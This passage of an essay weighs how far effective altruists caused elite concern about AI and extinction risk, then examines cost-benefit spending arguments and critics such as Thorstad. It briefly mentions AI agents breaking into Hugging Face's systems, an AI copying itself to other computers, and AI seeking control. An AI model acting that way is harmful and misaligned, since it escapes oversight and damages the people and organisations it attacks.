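Effective altruists have spent more than a decade trying to persuade others to take existential risk seriously, so some of the concern that senators and scientists now express may have started with effective altruists. Comparing them with other elites as if the groups were separate ignores this possible influence.

Few people can say exactly where an opinion came from, and persuaders tend to exaggerate their success. It helps to separate three grades of evidence:

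- Documented influence: the person says what persuaded them, or a record shows how the community changed what they did.
- Plausible influence: there was contact or money and the timing fits, but the same thing might have happened anyway.
- Coincidence in time: only the dates match.

"The community" here means effective altruists, rationalists and the organisations that depend mainly on their money.

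### Three books

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, credited the book with bringing philosophical rigour to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academia, but did not think it aimed at deep originality. The book quickly reached powerful people. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks, and in January 2015 gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, where Bostrom sat on the science advisory board, according to Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*. The next month Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. That December, Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI.

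Stephen Hawking's concern is harder to attribute to the community. Khatchadourian lists him among the physicists who echoed the book's warning, but he had published one with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark two months before the book came out. Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the community may still have contributed to that earlier warning.

Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020. The UN Development Programme's report that year included an essay by him on existential risk, as Bliss notes in *Existential Advocacy*, a 2024 study of the movement's lawyers. Guterres took up the subject a year later in *Our Common Agenda*. He used Bostrom's term, but the COVID-19 pandemic, then in its second year, could have prompted his concern without any influence from philosophers. *The Precipice* probably influenced Leigh too, since he came to the subject late and cites Ord.

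*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew praise from the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the former White House adviser Fiona Hill and several other former officials. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares presents their comments as a promising sign. Publishers collect favourable comments, so these don't show how many officials agree with the book. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted the book's proposals taken seriously but doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction.

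Soares also recalls dinners where people brought up AI-assisted terrorism and a sitting elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out. That official seems to have been worried already. So was Brad Sherman, who gave his own speech in 2007, long before he recommended the book at a hearing.

### Who organised and paid for the statements

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Without effective altruists the statement would probably not have existed, but there would still have been warnings. Altman had said in January that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", and Hinton had left Google at the start of May. Rishi Sunak's office first acknowledged an existential risk from AI five days before the statement appeared, just after he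 had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gathered scattered opinions into one document that García Martínez could later show to British parliamentarians.

The company heads also had ties to the community. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the first investors in Anthropic. The community therefore helped build some of the companies whose products now alarm politicians.

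The Future of Life Institute organised the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* and, in March 2023, a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The institute is only loosely part of effective altruism. Tallinn co-founded it, but its largest gift by far was cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who both signed the 2025 statement, come from political traditions independent of the movement.

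### Grants to universities and biosecurity centres

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start a centre for safe AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Three years later Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping control of advanced AI, which Bengio read in draft. But Russell had already asked, in his 1995 textbook, what would happen if AI research succeeded, so he might well have written *Human Compatible* without the grant.

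Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted" AI safety as a field, starting in 2015. Its best evidence is the MATS fellowship, which it first funded in 2019. Former fellows now make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. Some of them would have entered the field without MATS, though probably later, and others probably wouldn't have entered it at all.

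The grants for pandemic research built more on existing work. The funder gave $40 million to Johns Hopkins University and other institutions in the years before COVID-19, according to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*. It also paid for Clade X, a 2018 exercise in which former officials and a member of Congress acted out the response to an engineered virus. But the Johns Hopkins centre that ran Clade X had helped to run a smallpox exercise called Dark Winter in 2001, ten years before effective altruism had a name. The former senator Sam Nunn played the president in that exercise. The grants expanded this work and may have turned it towards more severe scenarios.

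Effective altruists probably made more of a difference in drawing attention to mirror bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned in *Science* against doing so. Coefficient had funded work on the danger. The scientists might eventually have recognized it without that funding, but few other funders pay people to look for threats that do not exist yet.

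### Fellows in Congress

In 2022 Open Philanthropy supported its first 15 technology policy fellows, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Of the 15, ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, including Max Katz, a physicist who joined the office of the Democratic senator Martin Heinrich. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the programme.

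Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, recounts the findings of Politico's October 2023 investigation into the fellowships. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a fellow whose salary came from Open Philanthropy. Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two committees that were developing AI rules. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

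Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Many also saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Karnofsky had helped to run Open Philanthropy and had sat on OpenAI's board, and he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million, but he said he ran it independently. Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts choose the work, and refused donors who wanted specific policies. He pointed out that fellows also worked on current problems, such as auditing AI tools for fairness, and that some former employees of AI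 companies were quite critical of those companies.

Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told the newspaper that it was a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put its staff in Congress, where they might write the rules. The newspaper also found nine placements with Republicans and six with Democrats, and noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a similar complaint about journalism, citing, among other stories, a favourable review of a book arguing that AI companies are risking human extinction.

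Despite Zwetsloot's assurances, Horizon could shape policy through its choice of fellows without instructing them. Effective altruism's opportunities board has advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, though Rutgers University has advertised the programme too. Only three of the first 15 fellows had biographies that mentioned work at institutes that study existential or long-term risk.

It is hard to show that a fellow changed what a senator thought. Heinrich, for example, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Katz arrived. Rounds is a more suggestive case, because he had a fellow in 2023 and later talked about people using AI to create pandemics, a danger that greatly worries Open Philanthropy. But Rounds also sits on the Armed Services Committee, where he could have heard about it from the military. The fellowship was also small compared with ordinary lobbying.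 Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, about 23 times what Open Philanthropy provided for that year's fellows.

### Advisers and lobbyists

Jason Matheny had more direct influence than any fellow. He founded a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, and later became head of RAND. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major White House action due the following week. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month.

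Muehlhauser, who moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Open Philanthropy, credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years. In his Effective Altruism Forum post, written as lukeprog, he says earlier writing on the subject influenced many of them. His examples of progress include government AI safety institutes and controls on chip exports. Bliss, who interviewed 53 people for his study, says the movement's advocates took a leading role in many official efforts on existential risk. He kept most of the projects confidential, so readers cannot check which ones he means.

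Matheny and Muehlhauser both have an interest in believing this work mattered. Officials also had military reasons to keep advanced chips from China, so they would probably have introduced some export controls without advice from people worried about extinction.

ControlAI's influence on British parliamentarians is much easier to document. According to lgonza and a co-author, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI when the campaign began. Few of the parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement would have signed anything similar without the campaign. ControlAI's briefings produced most of the signatures. British subscribers to its mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced only about five to ten signatories.

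It is less clear that effective altruism deserves the credit, because ControlAI shares the movement's main fear but is not necessarily part of it. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, came from Conjecture, a London AI company whose head has criticised effective altruists for being too close to the leading AI developers. lgonza and the co-author ask readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to donate to ControlAI, but do not name its existing funders.

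### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He was shocked that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, his technical reason for concern was that many copies of one digital model can share whatever any of them learns, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. Hinton concluded that such models might be a better form of intelligence than the brain.

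Hinton had known about the argument for years. Khatchadourian describes a 2015 conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Hinton continued his research anyway. He later told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

The community did help Hinton spread his views. In 2023 he told an audience in Cambridge that he had suddenly changed his mind a few months earlier, according to the New Statesman. The university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded with Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, organised his lecture there on digital and biological intelligence, according to DigitalRosh's *Two Paths to Intelligence*. Hinton also reasons much as Bostrom does. Brown quotes him as saying that an AI would soon see that gaining control helps it reach its other goals, which *Superintelligence*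 argues at length. He may have picked up this argument from people he knows, since he has named his former student Ilya Sutskever and two Toronto colleagues as AI safety researchers, according to the University of Toronto.

Yoshua Bengio has described his change of mind in more detail. He wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in catastrophic risk for about a decade. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says that *Human Compatible* made him more aware of the danger and that he understood its arguments. But he still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he kept feeling good about his work.

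Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it, TIME reports. At first he looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. After GPT-4 came out, he revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, began to read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

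So both men had heard the community's arguments years earlier, but they did not change their minds until the models improved. The same was true of Berger at Coefficient. He writes that he at first doubted that his colleagues' work on AI was as important or tractable as they thought, and that he kept half expecting progress to slow down.

Without effective altruism, Hinton and Bengio would probably still have become alarmed in 2023, but they might have found fewer people who could explain what worried them and a much smaller literature to read.

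### Concern from other sources

Effective altruism cannot explain why elites paid attention to nuclear war in the 1950s or to climate change in the 1990s. If anything, elites influenced effective altruism, since Rees wrote *Our Final Century* before the movement existed and later helped to found the Cambridge centre. People concerned with nuclear risk have also taken up AI independently. In January 2024 Hinton lectured to a University of Chicago course called "Are We Doomed?", which Galchen's *Are We Doomed?* (2024) describes. One of the course's teachers, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, helps to set the Doomsday Clock.

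The AI incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would have frightened people even without any philosophical arguments. But some of the people who explained the danger had ties to the effective altruism community. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack, is a Coefficient grantee, and Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning, once worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

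Chinese officials have their own reasons to fear a technology they cannot control, because the Communist Party tries to control every other source of power. The effective altruist community has had some contact with China. Since 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other leading Chinese researchers have met Bengio and Russell at a series of dialogues on AI safety, organised with help from an American nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded. No public evidence connects these meetings with the essay in *Qiushi*.

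The churches also have their own traditions. Pope John XXIII wrote an encyclical on peace and nuclear disarmament in 1963. Leo XIV has said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that he sees AI as a comparable upheaval. The Vatican did use the phrase "existential risk" when discussing autonomous weapons in a 2025 document on AI, so at least the community's vocabulary had spread to the Vatican.

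| Attention | Evidence of the community's influence |
|---|---|
| Musk's and Altman's interest in AI risk, 2014–15 | Documented |
| Guterres's report | Documented for the term, plausible for the concern |
| *Statement on AI Risk* | Documented for the statement, plausible for some signers' beliefs |
| Scientists' warning about mirror bacteria | Documented for the funding, plausible for the warning |
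| Senators who hosted fellows | Plausible |
| Parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement | Documented for ControlAI, plausible for effective altruism |
| Hinton's and Bengio's alarm | Plausible for their arguments; new AI models prompted the change |
| Congress in September 2026 | Plausible |
| The *Qiushi* essay | Coincidence in time |
| Leo XIV's encyclical | Coincidence in time |
| Nuclear and climate concern before 2000 | None |

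### If the attention was borrowed

If effective altruists caused most of elites' current attention to extinction from AI, it seems fair to say that elites neglected the subject in earlier years, because they took it up only when others urged them to. The success of ControlAI's briefings fits this account, because it suggests that many politicians had never heard the argument before.

But the same history weakens a point effective altruists often make, that eminent people now agree with them. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it is not. Three experts who reach that view independently multiply the odds that the danger is real by eight, but if two of them are repeating the third, the odds only double. The one-in-six estimate in Singer's appeal came from Ord, so the appeal adds little evidence for it, even though its signatories are distinguished.

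If elites became concerned independently of effective altruists, both conclusions reverse. Their agreement then supports the effective altruist view, and they look less neglectful because they responded when the evidence appeared.

AI seems to fall between these cases. The community supplied much of the vocabulary, money and organisation, but the most eminent scientists became concerned because the models improved. Hinton's and Bengio's concern is the strongest independent support for the argument, because both had the expertise to find a flaw in it and strong personal reasons to want one. Bengio also supports the charge of neglect, since he writes that he had not been paying enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

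When a parliamentarian signs after scanning a list of famous names, the signature makes a law more likely, but it is no further evidence that the danger is real.

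## Whether low attention is neglect or reasoned disagreement

Low spending on a danger is neglect only if it falls short of some standard. The easiest standard to defend to a finance ministry is the cost-benefit test that governments already apply to road safety and air pollution, because it requires no opinion about the far future.

### What a cost-benefit test would justify

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million. American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

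About 340 million people live in the United States, so a programme that cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, would save 340,000 American lives in expectation. At $14.2 million per life, that is worth about $4.8 trillion, or roughly a sixth of annual US economic output. If the benefit came only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year would reduce its present value to about $2.5 trillion. These figures leave out foreigners and future generations. They are also upper limits on spending, since anyone who can get the same cut for less should spend less.

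Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, do a more cautious version of this calculation. They consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, value each American life at only $7 million and discount at 7 percent. On these assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade is worth $646 billion to the United States. They expect this to cost less than $400 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and the benefit to them alone would cover the cost. They think a 0.5-percentage-point cut is more realistic, and with less cautious assumptions they put the benefit at over 20 times the cost.

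Nearly all of the money on Shulman and Thornley's list would go to biosecurity, including prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for unknown pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade. Private donors may already be spending faster than that in 2026, so judged against this list, biosecurity would have a large shortfall and AI perhaps none. But Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every measure that passes the test, so the list is not a complete budget.

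They avoid a longtermist standard, under which the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly. That standard would require a government to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove any government that tried.

Another approach rejects cost-benefit analysis. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats the harm from irreversible ruin as infinite, so no finite gain can justify any chance of it. This may be a useful warning against certain gambles, but it cannot be used to decide how much to spend on reducing risk. Almost any policy, including a precaution, has some tiny chance of contributing to disaster, so the rule would forbid it.

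### How far the answer moves

The $4.8 trillion figure assumes that the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 points, which depends on how large the risk is and how much of it spending can remove. The table repeats the first calculation, without discounting, for different views on both.

| Risk of extinction this decade | Value to Americans of removing 1% of the risk | Value of removing 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
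| 10% | $4.8 trillion | $48 trillion |
| 1% | $480 billion | $4.8 trillion |
| 0.1% | $48 billion | $480 billion |
| 0.01% | $4.8 billion | $48 billion |

The $48 trillion is more than the country produces in a year, so nobody should take it literally. Economists measure the value of a statistical life from small risks, and that value stops making sense when people would have to give up most of their income.

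The lower rows matter more for the dispute. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, or about 0.13 percent a decade. Removing a tenth of that ten-year risk would be worth around $620 billion, or between $310 billion and $460 billion after discounting at 7 or 3 percent. A $400 billion programme would therefore roughly break even on the forecasts of people sceptical about extinction, before counting the smaller disasters it would prevent.

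The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of income a selfish population should spend on AI risk alone. His rule of thumb multiplies three numbers:

- the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1 percent more on reducing it, which he puts at 0.01 or more
- the size of the risk, for which he uses 1 percent
- the value of a person's remaining life, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year

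The product is 1.8 percent, so spending would be 1.8 percent of GDP. His full model allows for diminishing returns and gives much larger answers. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
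| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people matter, but only as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best share of GDP to spend, because the problem is then cheaper to solve. But if spending is too ineffective, the best amount is zero, as happens when the risk is only 0.1 percent or the removable share is a fifth of the baseline figure. Jones ran the model 10 million times with random assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

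Even 1 percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, more than a hundred times what private funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. AI safety is severely neglected by this standard, but it may already get as much funding as it would under Shulman and Thornley's list.

These economists also disagree about how much spending would reduce the risk. At Jones's baseline rate, $400 billion would cut it by less than 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to cut it by at least 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley therefore assume that money is about twenty times as effective, though their estimate covers more dangers than AI. Neither estimate is well supported. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds like this one and say it seems plausible that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

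Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". In their model, even someone who thinks the risk is very low should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. But the model assumes that this payment buys complete safety, which no one can currently offer. The figure shows how much people have to lose, but it doesn't establish how much of that loss a real research budget would prevent.

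### Why attention might fall short

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who teaches a Fletcher School course on the end of the world, gives several reasons why societies prepare badly. One is that politicians can take credit for responding to a crisis but hardly ever for preventing one, because voters rarely imagine what would have happened otherwise.

He offers no data in that post, but there is good evidence for the claim. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential election results with federal disaster spending, county by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. The COVID-19 pandemic fits the pattern. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of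 GDP once the danger was visible, far more than the country had ever spent on preparing.

Leigh's explanation, that the unborn cannot vote and each country hopes others will pay, is also somewhat persuasive. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, so a US government that counts only its own citizens ignores most of the lives it would save. This could explain why nobody funds the expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley's example is a $1 trillion project that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which on their cautious figures would be too expensive for the United States alone but a bargain for a group of countries. But Leigh's account cannot explain why the United States passes over measures whose benefits to Americans alone would cover their cost within a decade, if Shulman and Thornley are right that such measures exist.

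Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, describes a third cause in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall the end of the world. They also tend to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. The threat of lawsuits does not correct for this, since a company that destroyed civilisation would never have to pay damages.

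Yudkowsky had collected similar evidence in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). In one experiment, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people value 200,000 birds about as much as 2,000, they may also fail to grasp the difference between a million deaths and eight billion.

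These biases do not all push people towards complacency. Yudkowsky's chapter also covers the conjunction fallacy, in which adding vivid details makes a story seem more likely when it should seem less likely. This may make detailed accounts of an AI takeover seem more likely than they are. The public also thinks extinction is more likely than superforecasters do, which is odd if people simply fail to imagine the danger. The psychological research is better evidence that people's estimates of extinction risk are unreliable than that they are too low.

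Lack of staff is a more mundane explanation, and García Martínez's meetings in Britain support it. But overworked offices neglect whatever nobody presses them to do, so we also need to explain why so few people press legislators about extinction. Drezner suggests that interest groups rarely form around dangers that seem decades away and would affect everyone equally. That leaves the issue to a few rich donors, whose ideas he mostly dislikes. He thinks longtermism takes a reasonable concern for future generations to absurd lengths, and he wants other foundations to pay for better thinking about the same risks. He agrees with effective altruists that elites neglect existential risk, but he thinks one bad result of that neglect is the influence of effective altruists.

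Fear of ridicule is harder to measure, because people who keep quiet for this reason seldom say so. Astronomers who wanted money to search for dangerous asteroids used to complain of a "giggle factor", though NASA eventually took on the search. The senior Democrat who told a reporter that extreme predictions damage credibility spoke anonymously. In a case from academic philosophy, the philosopher whose work suffered was a sceptic.

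### Thorstad's case that the stakes are smaller

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism. He admires the movement's work on poverty but has written several papers against its turn to existential risk. Editors at two journals rejected one of these papers, on power-seeking AI, without review. He told Pierson and Gibert on their bioethics podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*) that one editor worried even a "critical takedown" could lend legitimacy to the arguments it attacked.

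Part of his case is mathematical. *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model, taken from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 percent a century, and nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent.

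If people halve the risk in their own century and change nothing afterwards, the gain is half of *v*, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. Even removing the century's risk gains just one extra century, because the same danger returns in the next. Pessimists about extinction therefore have less reason than optimists to think that survival this century secures an enormous future. Thorstad compares humanity to a patient offered a gruelling treatment with an even chance of success. A 34-year-old should probably take it, but a 95-year-old might reasonably prefer a few comfortable months.

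Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to particular estimates. Bostrom calculated that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, assuming humanity could otherwise last a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century would have to be less than 2 in a million, whereas Ord puts this century's risk at one in six. Bostrom's seemingly tiny cut would therefore require an enormous reduction in risk, sustained for ten million centuries.

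Thorstad also reworks a well-known estimate of the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. By one of its three methods, the spending would save a year of life for between $18 and $50. The estimate did not account for the chance that something other than a pandemic would kill everyone anyway. Once Thorstad includes a total risk of 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

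The usual reply is that the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply and stay low. If so, surviving this century secures a long future. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within 10 or 20 centuries and never rise again. Yet the people who expect such a drop attribute today's risk to technology, which will presumably keep advancing.

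Longtermists can reply that even a small chance of a very long future is worth a lot. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives an example in which the risk is only 0.001 percent every thousand years, which leaves humanity a less than 0.005 percent chance of lasting a billion years. Multiplying that chance by the 10^16 lives in Bostrom's scenario still gives about 450 billion lives. Thorstad, who often hears this kind of reply after his talks, says that the longtermist case can survive one of his objections reducing the estimated value by a factor of a hundred million, but probably not the combined effect of all his objections.

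Thorstad's mathematics is a serious problem for anyone who says that elites should put extinction ahead of everything else. It is a much smaller problem for the cost-benefit standard, which leaves out the distant future. Even in his simple model, removing a hundredth of this century's risk is worth a hundredth of a century of human life, which is 10 billion years of life if 10 billion people are alive. At the $100 that the best global health charities spend to save a year of life, a programme that removed that much risk would be worth $1 trillion.

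A sceptic who defends current spending therefore has to argue that the risk is very small or that money cannot reduce it. Thorstad argues for the first in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, which disputes leading estimates for climate change, AI and biological weapons. But if $10 billion could remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI, it would be worth spending, before discounting, as long as that risk was above about 1 in 5,000 this decade.

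Thorstad doubts that evidence can settle this kind of disagreement. He told Pierson and Gibert that he and the effective altruists he talks to usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence either way. They find claims like "robots are going to kill us" plausible, he finds them crazy, and neither side can give further reasons. If he is right, two people could study the question for years and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, without either of them neglecting it.

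### AI and the institutions around it

The AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with the alarm about superintelligence for different reasons. In November 2026 they announced a new research organisation and set out its outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

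Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. People who predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease ignore this obstacle, and many who point it out stop there. Kapoor and his colleagues want to ask how to make trials faster while keeping them safe. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that a powerful enough model would remove all such obstacles.

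The same view shapes their approach to danger. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on making each one safe. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

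These researchers have not neglected the subject. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species.

Their point about obstacles is persuasive for AI's benefits but less so for its dangers. A hospital has to approve a new drug before anyone takes it, but OpenAI's agents did not need Hugging Face's approval to break into its systems. Resilience helps, since a well-defended company is harder to attack. People who fear superintelligence disagree with them mainly about whether resilience would be enough against a system much more capable than its defenders.

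Both sides also speculate about each other's motives. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, attributes much of the essay's popularity to readers who would like it to be true. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that debates about AI grow out of 1990s science fiction, and call its continuing influence a "scandal". People do believe things because they are comforting or exciting. That is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show which side has the better ones.

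### Does work on ordinary harms cover the extreme ones?

A minister who never mentions extinction might still reduce the risk of it by preparing for ordinary pandemics. Shulman and Thornley's case for biosecurity spending is the best example. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year. The measures they list would cost less than that, so the country should fund them even if nobody believes an engineered virus could end humanity.

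Cremer and Kemp (2024) give a methodological reason to think this way. They say existential risk researchers rely on simple models of individual threats and have moved away from good practice in fields such as disaster risk reduction. Researchers in those fields also study what makes people vulnerable, and many causes of vulnerability are the same in small and large disasters. Food reserves, for example, help after both a failed harvest and a nuclear winter.

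Thorstad goes further and thinks talk of extinction has made ordinary harms from AI harder to address. He blames it for a backlash against all regulation, citing the failure of a Californian safety bill and the lack of needed rules on problems such as fraud and deepfake pornography. Pierson was not convinced, and pointed to the many jobs and grants for work on bias and misinformation. California has since passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI, so the backlash did not last there.

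But protection against common harms sometimes makes rare ones worse. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes research finding that dams and levees make floods less frequent, but people then feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the floods that do come cause enough extra damage to raise the yearly average. Other extreme dangers have no ordinary version that people can practise on. No hospital has treated an infection caused by mirror bacteria, and a law against deepfakes does not stop an AI system from copying itself to another company's computers. The argument from ordinary harms is strong for pandemics, partly right for nuclear war and AI, and no help with dangers nobody has faced.

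### Should silence from elites count as evidence?

In his 2013 LessWrong post *Common Sense as a Prior*, Nick Beckstead proposed a rule for people who disagree with most others. They should start from what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. The group must be broad, and many others must also see its members as trustworthy, so that people can't follow the rule just by listening to their friends. Beckstead allowed for unusual conclusions, but thought that anyone who reached one should be able to persuade such a group with good arguments.

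This rule concerns what trustworthy people *would* think if they had the evidence, so the opinion of someone who has never looked at it counts for little. Most trustworthy people do not act as if extinction were likely, but this is weaker evidence against effective altruists than it seems if those people have not looked at the evidence. In 2015, Matthews made the mistake of giving too much weight to uninformed opinion in the case of banks and insurers.

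Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against the general assumption that if something were important, somebody would already be dealing with it. He thinks the assumption works for share prices, because anyone who spots a mistake can get rich by correcting it, but fails where decision-makers gain nothing from being right, where they cannot tell good information from bad, or where everyone would have to change at once. His own example is his wife's winter depression. The usual light box had not helped, so he filled their home with far more bright bulbs than doctors recommend, and it seemed to work. He could find no study that had tried this.

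Extinction fits Yudkowsky's description well. An insurer cannot lose money on extinction because nobody would be left to file claims, a senator gets no votes for preventing a disaster that never happens, and an academic who writes about it may annoy an editor. These incentives are good reasons not to treat elites' silence as a considered verdict, but they don't show that the danger is real, because they would also keep people quiet about an imaginary one. A crank can also use the argument to dismiss every expert who disagrees. Yudkowsky knows this, and advises people who think they have beaten the experts to make bets, run tests and admit their mistakes.

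The two positions are closer than they look. Beckstead's rule works once trustworthy people have examined a question, and Yudkowsky explains why they may never have done so, so it matters a great deal whether they have examined this one.

### Never considered, or considered and rejected

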